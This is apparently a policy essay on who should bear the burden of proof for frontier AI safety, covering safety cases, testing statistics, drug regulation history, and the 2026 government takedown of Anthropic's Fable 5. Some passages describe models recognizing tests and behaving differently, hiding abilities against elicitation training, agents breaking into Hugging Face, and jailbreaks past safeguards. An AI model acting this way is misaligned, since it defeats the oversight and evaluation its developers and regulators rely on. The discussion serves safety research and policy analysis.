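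Price also describes the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after a NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded with seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a flight review normally required proof that it was safe. The stakes were the same under either rule. The engineers' data were too limited to prove either claim, so the change of burden may have decided the outcome.

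Boisjoly's testimony is a good reason to make whoever wants to launch a rocket show that it is safe. That reason depends partly on the stakes, but also on the fact that NASA and its contractors had the data, chose the date and could have waited for a warmer day.

A law with a low threshold can place the burden of persuasion on either side. If the threshold is 1%, the law could require the state to show that *p* is above 1%, or require the developer to show that it is below. If the evidence supports a firm estimate of 5%, the run stops under both laws. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.03% to 24%, a judge might be unable to say which side of the threshold *p* is on, and whoever had the burden would lose. A judge willing to use the middle of that range would stop the run under either law, unless someone produced evidence that *p* was near the bottom.

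A low threshold for restricting a run puts pressure on the developer even when the state has the burden of persuasion. The state could meet its burden with a credible account of how the run might end in catastrophe and some evidence for an estimate of a few percent. The developer would then have to answer with evidence or lose. But somebody has to supply the first evidence, and a safety test is equally valuable whether the developer or a government laboratory runs it. Unequal stakes lower the amount of evidence a government needs before it restricts a run, but they do not by themselves determine who must produce that evidence. That depends on other things, such as who has access to the model and who can test it most cheaply.

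## What demonstrating safety would require

A developer who has to show that a model is safe needs to know what would count as showing it. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries use a safety case for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to check mainly whether companies had followed set design rules. After a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about what else might go wrong. A company that writes a safety case has to explain why its own plant or aircraft is safe enough.

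### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means, for example a limit on the yearly chance of a fatal accident. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the system and with what safeguards. The evidence includes test results and expert reports, and the argument connects the evidence to the objective through a series of smaller claims. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

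Someone outside the developer's team should then look for gaps, before a board or a regulator makes the decision. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burdens of both production and persuasion. The law can use a safety case in different ways. British regulators must approve one before they license a nuclear plant or an offshore oil installation. Buhl and colleagues point out that a government could instead require AI developers to submit safety cases without having the power to block a release, which would leave only a burden of production. A regulator could also consult the safety case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

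### A small case about biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through an online service for a year and claims that it does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer first has to define "materially", perhaps as raising a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work by more than half compared with using the ordinary internet.

Nobody can safely test this claim by asking people to make weapons. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests using harmless tasks that require similar skills. A red team, a group of experts who think like attackers, chooses the tasks.

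| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The red team has found the main ways a novice could use the model | The red team's report | A method the experts missed |
| The harmless tasks need the same skills as the dangerous work | Expert opinion on each task | A difficult step that no task covers |
| Novices with the model do not do materially better than novices with the internet | A randomized trial | Too few participants to detect a difference |
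| The trial brought out everything the model can do | Tests without safeguards, and after extra training on the tasks | Real users who are better at questioning the model |
| The first four claims will hold all year | Good security for the weights, and a margin of safety in the results | New software that makes the model more capable |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that could support the third sub-claim. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on producing a virus. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety filters turned off. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

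This apparently reassuring result is very uncertain because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for a novice's chance of finishing with the models runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the chance without them. The developer promised an increase of no more than 50%, and the interval includes much larger increases, so a developer with the burden of persuasion would lose on this evidence. A state that had to prove material help would also lose.

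Other evidence is less favourable to the developer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, although the tasks took place on a computer, not in a laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A safety case for a new model therefore cannot rely on the 2025 trial.

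Some developers have already had to give up this kind of argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The top claim then has to be about the model together with its safeguards, and a reviewer has to test both. The biosecurity organization SecureBio did this for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), when testers switched off the separate filters, an early version seldom refused one type of dangerous request that earlier models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. The early version had looked fine with the filters on, so a reviewer with access only to the finished product would have missed the problem.

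### Four kinds of argument

The biological weapons case began as an argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. They describe three other kinds and compare all four to reasons for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of security might vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

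Inability arguments are the most practical, but they stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to do half of all paid mental work would also have some dangerous abilities. Control arguments are based on the claim that restraints around a model would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it were capable of causing one.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer first shows that the model behaved well wherever testers could judge its behaviour, and then that it will keep behaving well in use. The second step is much harder because some failures are too rare to appear in testing and conditions can change after release. For example, millions of users may try harder than the testers did to get around the model's training. Clymer and colleagues worry most about a model that behaves well only until it has a good chance of getting away with something worse.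 Under a deference argument, people accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe, so they first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

The same paper rates sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how convincing they could be, and whether they would work for much more powerful models. None gets the highest rating on all three.

Later papers have extended and criticized this scheme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates and a longer list of types of claim, argument and evidence, including data from models in use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that, on one measure, adding the same surrounding software raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. Results for a model alone may not hold once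 such software is added, so a safety case should name the whole system that the developer tested.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. Feakins and colleagues want a developer's safety case to begin before training, with decisions such as which data to leave out, and to continue until the model is retired. Their example covers biological and other weapons, as well as models that hide their aims, with evidence from each stage. This approach would give a regulator something to examine before a training run starts, though most of the evidence at that point would concern the developer's plans.

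### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes making this kind of demonstration a legal duty. Regulators would list the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and a developer could not proceed until it showed that its activities stay below every limit. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

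They would accept technical evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. For example, they describe a test in which a company trains two models to behave identically, one because it follows instructions and the other only because it believes someone is watching. The company then has to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the weights from theft, that its staff take safety seriously and that it has a plan for emergencies.

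The proposal is clearer than most about the standard of proof, but it still leaves gaps. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means little without a period or a unit, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model is much stricter than the same limit per day. The limits also need a justification. By the threshold formula, 1 in 100,000 is about right if the catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as losing the model's benefits. Wasil and colleagues do say that regulators should weigh costs and benefits when setting the actual figures.

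### Why the developer should do the work

Buhl and colleagues give practical reasons for making developers responsible for showing safety. Developers know more about their models, and know it earlier, than outsiders do, and they employ most of the experts. Some of their knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires it. There are also only a few frontier developers, and training is so expensive that any company able to do it can probably afford the paperwork. To run the same tests, a government would have to obtain the model, hire the staff and learn how the system works, which the developer has already done.

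It also seems fair that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay to investigate the risk. Strangers who gain little from a training run should not have to fund research into whether it endangers them. This argument is weaker if most of the benefits go to the public, for example through new medicines, and weaker still for a university or charity that makes no profit.

These reasons strongly support a burden of production, but they are less convincing for a burden of persuasion, because a developer could hand over everything it knows without settling whether the system is safe. A company that profits from a release also has a reason to run the tests it expects to pass, and the more the developer knows relative to the regulator, the harder this is for the regulator to notice. So the reasons for making developers produce the evidence are also reasons for letting somebody else check it.

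### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer tests a model *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent of each other and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the developer cannot reject with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

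*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

Asking three million questions may be feasible if a computer can ask them and mark the answers, but running three million laboratory trials with people is not. Even if none of the 77 novices with access to models had completed the core tasks, the result would have shown only that the success rate for such people was below about 4%. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 novices.

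A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. If people will use a model *N* times, keeping the expected number of failures below one requires a rate below 1/*N*. To show that, the developer would have to run about 3*N* tests without a failure, or three times as many tests as the model will have uses.

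Engineers get around this by using what they know about how a system works. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with several independent brakes. If two brakes fail independently, each less than once in a thousand uses, both fail together less than once in a million. The manufacturer can show this with about 90% confidence by testing each brake about 3,000 times without a failure. But if the second brake fails in half the cases where the first does, both could fail as often as once in 2,000 uses. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another, because models that learned from similar data can make the same mistake, and the same trick may fool both.

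### Models that recognize tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that tests resemble real use. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only during tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Some models also remark unprompted that they are being tested. The same paper cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test conversations with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

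A model that can recognize a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour hardly changes when they say they are being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity that represents being tested. Models can also behave worse in tests because they conclude that their actions there have no real consequences. The evidence is mixed, but at least one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

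Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of its *n* tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests provide information, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If *r* is 90%, three million clean tests show only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the model recognizes every test, the results provide no information about the rate. The developer does not know *r* and cannot get it from Li and colleagues' scores, which measure what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted.

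Developers can partly defend inability arguments by giving the model extra training on the dangerous task, which should bring out an ability it has been hiding. Clymer and colleagues, who suggest this, add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. For trustworthiness arguments, developers can look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied showed whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. A developer that finds this signal may be able to suppress it and test the model again. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had deliberately trained to act differently in tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. The same method may not work on a model that learned the habit by itself.

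### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

Opponents object that if developers must prove their models safe, no model will ever pass. De Jasay's point that nobody can prove an act harmless supports this objection, as does the fact that 3/*n* never reaches zero, however large *n* becomes. A law that literally required proof of safety would in effect be a ban.

Advocates reply that no industry works this way. Feakins and colleagues note that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive leak, and that regulators, operators and the public must decide how much of that risk to tolerate. British law generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A developer would likewise have to meet a stated standard for a limited claim, such as that a particular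 model, offered through a specified service with specified filters, will stay below a set level of risk for one year. It would have to make the case again after that year.

This answers the literal objection well, but how strict the demand is then depends on the standard. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of an acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues' example is one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. For a model in use for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. Requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" isn't enough either, because a developer could add every practicable safeguard and still have a very dangerous model.

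For the most capable models, even a limited claim may be impossible to support. No one can run 300,000 trials to see how often a highly capable AI escapes human control, so the evidence would have to come mostly from understanding the model. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues said that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and Buhl and colleagues said that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. Developers have better tools now, but if those tools are still inadequate, a strict standard would stop such models until the science improves. Some advocates would welcome that, but they should defend it as a temporary ban, by comparing the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead, rather than present it as a routine requirement.

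### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has criticized safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. As Clymer and colleagues summarize her criticism, safety arguments often leave out important dangers, and reviewers may not notice what is missing.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board, even though the type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would concentrate on how an aircraft might fail. Clymer and colleagues want both safety cases and risk cases for AI. One group of experts would argue that the system is safe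 and another that it is dangerous, as in a trial, and governments would fund the second group so that it could match the first.

Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They agree that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision someone has already made. They propose that engineers keep a running list of hazards from the start of a project and build the case from that. The two remedies are compatible, since a list of hazards helps honest engineers avoid fooling themselves, while an opposing team is more useful when a company has a reason to hide something. Little research supports either remedy. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little hard evidence even on whether ordinary safety cases prevent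 accidents, although most people who use them think they do.

### Assessors inside the companies

An opposing team can find little if it sees only what the company chooses to show. Until recently, outside experts usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

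Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is too late. A model might do its worst damage inside the developer's own systems, months before release, and outsiders who see only the model cannot judge how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research adds that evaluators need deeper access when models can recognize tests. It sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its example is strong. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026 during development, and testing the final version could not have prevented that.

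Two companies have since given outside assessors internal access. Anthropic has given staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It hopes to close the gap between what it knows and what outsiders know. OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

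These arrangements address several of the problems with safety cases. An assessor inside the company can see tests the developer ran but left out of its safety case, examine versions of a model from partway through training, and compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in everyday work for staff. But the companies still decide whom to admit and what those assessors may see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

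Publishing the evidence is also difficult. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check most of its reasons. A regulator deciding whether a developer had met its burden of persuasion would need to see the unredacted evidence, or it would be relying on METR's judgement instead of its own.

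## How an approving authority can err

A regulator with access to all of a developer's evidence can still decide wrongly, and may keep making the same kind of mistake. The officials who judge a safety case have careers to protect. Companies want rules that suit them, and politicians may have a grudge against a particular company. The best evidence on how officials' incentives affect their decisions comes from American drug regulation.

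### Why officials may refuse too often

If an official approves a drug that kills people, newspapers print the victims' names and Congress asks who signed the approval. When patients die because the official delayed a drug that would have saved them, their families seldom learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse or delay, even when approval would save more lives. When setting the threshold for restriction, such an official gives too little weight to the harm from a wrongful restriction.

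Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, an FDA doctor, recalled in *To America's Health* (2000) that his team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months. His supervisor refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday, then got the supervisor's boss to sign.

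The argument depends on the victims of delay being invisible, but they are not always invisible. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency created a quicker route for drugs against serious diseases. With AI, people whose illnesses an unreleased model would have helped to cure have no way of knowing it, but users of a released model notice at once if they lose access to it. Officials therefore have more reason to be overcautious before a release than after it.

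### Drug approval after thalidomide

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Under an American law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of thalidomide's safety was poor. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. The drug never went on sale in the United States, although some American women received it from doctors who were testing it.

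Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required a company to wait for the FDA's approval instead of treating its silence as permission. The company also had to prove in well-controlled trials that its drug was effective, in addition to showing that it was safe. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had stopped on safety grounds under the old law. Her success is evidence for prior approval in general, but not for requiring proof that a drug works.

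In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the amendments' effects. He used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared afterwards under the old law. He predicted about 40 a year, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones.

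Peltzman then estimated how much money patients had saved by no longer buying useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors soon stop prescribing a drug that does not work, so if many new drugs before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have fallen after launch. He found little sign of this and concluded that the savings were small. Overall, he thought the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

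Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the amendments had caused. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it also fell in countries that had not passed such a law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly halved it, which is still a large effect. Britain is an imperfect comparison, however, because it introduced its own safety checks in 1964.

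Peltzman's low estimate of the benefits is easier to challenge, because doctors often cannot tell from experience whether a drug works. In the 1980s they widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack. A controlled trial then found that patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. The FDA also reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found about three in ten to be ineffective, which suggests that many useless drugs had been selling well enough to stay on the market.

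Later research on approval speed supports the charge of overcaution. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, on the condition that it meet review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew. Speeding up reviews should not have produced such a large net gain if the agency had already been balancing the two errors correctly, although some of the gain came from having more staff.

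An approving authority can be too strict about drugs for one disease and too lenient about drugs for another. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. The FDA's usual limit is 2.5%. They found that it should be about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1 and 2% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

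None of these figures apply directly to frontier models, because a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it and the FDA can withdraw it, while a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never used it. The drug evidence still gives good reason to expect that an AI licensing agency would sometimes do considerable harm by refusing licenses, and that nobody would notice this harm unless the agency were required to measure it.

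### When companies shape the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. A company gains a great deal from a favourable rule and can afford to lobby for it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had admitted no new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

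An agency captured by the companies it regulates can wrongly restrict their competitors, or trust the companies too readily and wrongly permit their products. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Both errors are possible with frontier AI. A company with thousands of employees can write a long safety case more easily than a new competitor can. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). But a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that asks for it, so the accusation does not settle whether requiring approval is justified.

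The problem remains if private auditors make the judgement. Under an Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects the auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and wants a federal agency to license them and set rules on conflicts of interest. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a single central regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He proposes several competing private certifiers, each authorized by the government, and would shield participating developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competition makes it harder for one body to shut out a new company, but it also lets developers shop for a lenient certifier, so Ball's scheme depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw authorization.

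### Approval as leverage

An authority that can withhold something a company needs can use that power for unrelated purposes. In 1972, during the Watergate scandal, President Richard Nixon talked privately about making trouble for the *Washington Post* when its television licences came up for renewal. Some of his associates then challenged the licences of two of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept the licences, but only after an expensive legal fight.

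By June 2026 Anthropic already had a serious dispute with the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and the company wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When negotiations failed, the government told federal agencies to stop using the models and designated the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. A court blocked the sanctions while the case continued, and the digital rights group EFF called them unconstitutional retaliation.

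### Fable 5 goes offline

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order specified that it did not authorize compulsory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that used it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes an earlier report that Anthropic had notified the government several times and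 that the government "did not object".

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic about it, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

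At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

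The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Neither the government nor Amazon published the findings at the time.

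Anthropic mainly argued that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. This is good evidence that the incident did little harm, but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. As a commenter on the forum post *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* pointed out, someone who can get past the safeguards to find a minor flaw might use the same method to find one that only Fable could discover. Anthropic replied that the request fell within a margin of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and that nobody had shown a way to get past that margin to the model's dangerous abilities.

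### Who had to persuade whom

After the letter, Anthropic could no longer offer its model until it persuaded the Commerce Department to let it resume, although the department had not had to persuade anyone before acting. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that this type of letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application gets. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe what the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found before the letter went out.

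Nobody publicly told Anthropic what it had to prove. Sacks said the company only had to fix the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded safeguards no one could get past, which many security experts think are impossible for any current model. A source quoted by Axios said the answer might be an "attitude fix" that made everyone feel "safe, secure and happy". A company can test whether it has blocked a particular technique, but it can't test whether officials feel that way.

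Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

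Besides a repair, the government obtained Anthropic's promises of earlier access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Some of these promises are sensible safety measures, but Anthropic made them while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to go public, so they are poor evidence of what it would have agreed to freely.

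Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hoped governments would use to decide when to act. A jailbreak would score low on one of the four criteria if existing tools could do the same thing. Anthropic had used that argument to defend itself in June. The criterion is reasonable, and the company invited other developers to join. Still, if the government adopts the scale unchanged, the companies it regulates will have helped decide what counts as dangerous.

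### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody gave

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it said that it had agreed because this seemed the best path to a wider release within weeks, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

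CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. Altman thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

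The review was fairly quick. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair, because nobody published what CAISI was testing for, what result would have been good enough, or what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. Kessler came close to answering the last question in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

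### How supporters and critics read it

Officials said the controls were a last resort after they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that Fable could help operate a cyber weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. The commenter who doubted Fable's safeguards disliked the procedure but hoped that "the burden of proof of safety shifts towards the companies". The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, also accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

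Many computer security experts thought the government's controls had made the public less safe, since defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do. Nearly 80 signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and the number later grew to nearly 150. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. This is a serious problem for any system that depends on developers producing evidence, because a company that expects an honest report to get its model banned has a reason to test less.

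Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but untested. Users of Fable send it questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this access is probably not an export under the department's own rules. It also notes that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries to cover foreigners everywhere.

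Whether the government was punishing Anthropic is harder to settle. It left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, although that model could find the same flaws, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated Anthropic's trouble. But an official said that only Mythos had reached the level of ability that worried the government, and within two weeks the White House was restricting OpenAI too, so a vendetta is less likely to be the whole explanation. Officials had also just received a warning from the head of one of the world's largest companies. If they had ignored it and a serious attack had followed, they would have been blamed, so the ordinary incentive towards caution could explain much of what they did without malice.

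The Center for American Progress worries more about what the power allows than about why officials used it in June. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but kept it secret. The public might therefore not find out if a president let one political party have a new model before an election and denied it to the other, or held back a company that competes with one his family had invested in.

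### What a hearing, a time limit or a court could fix

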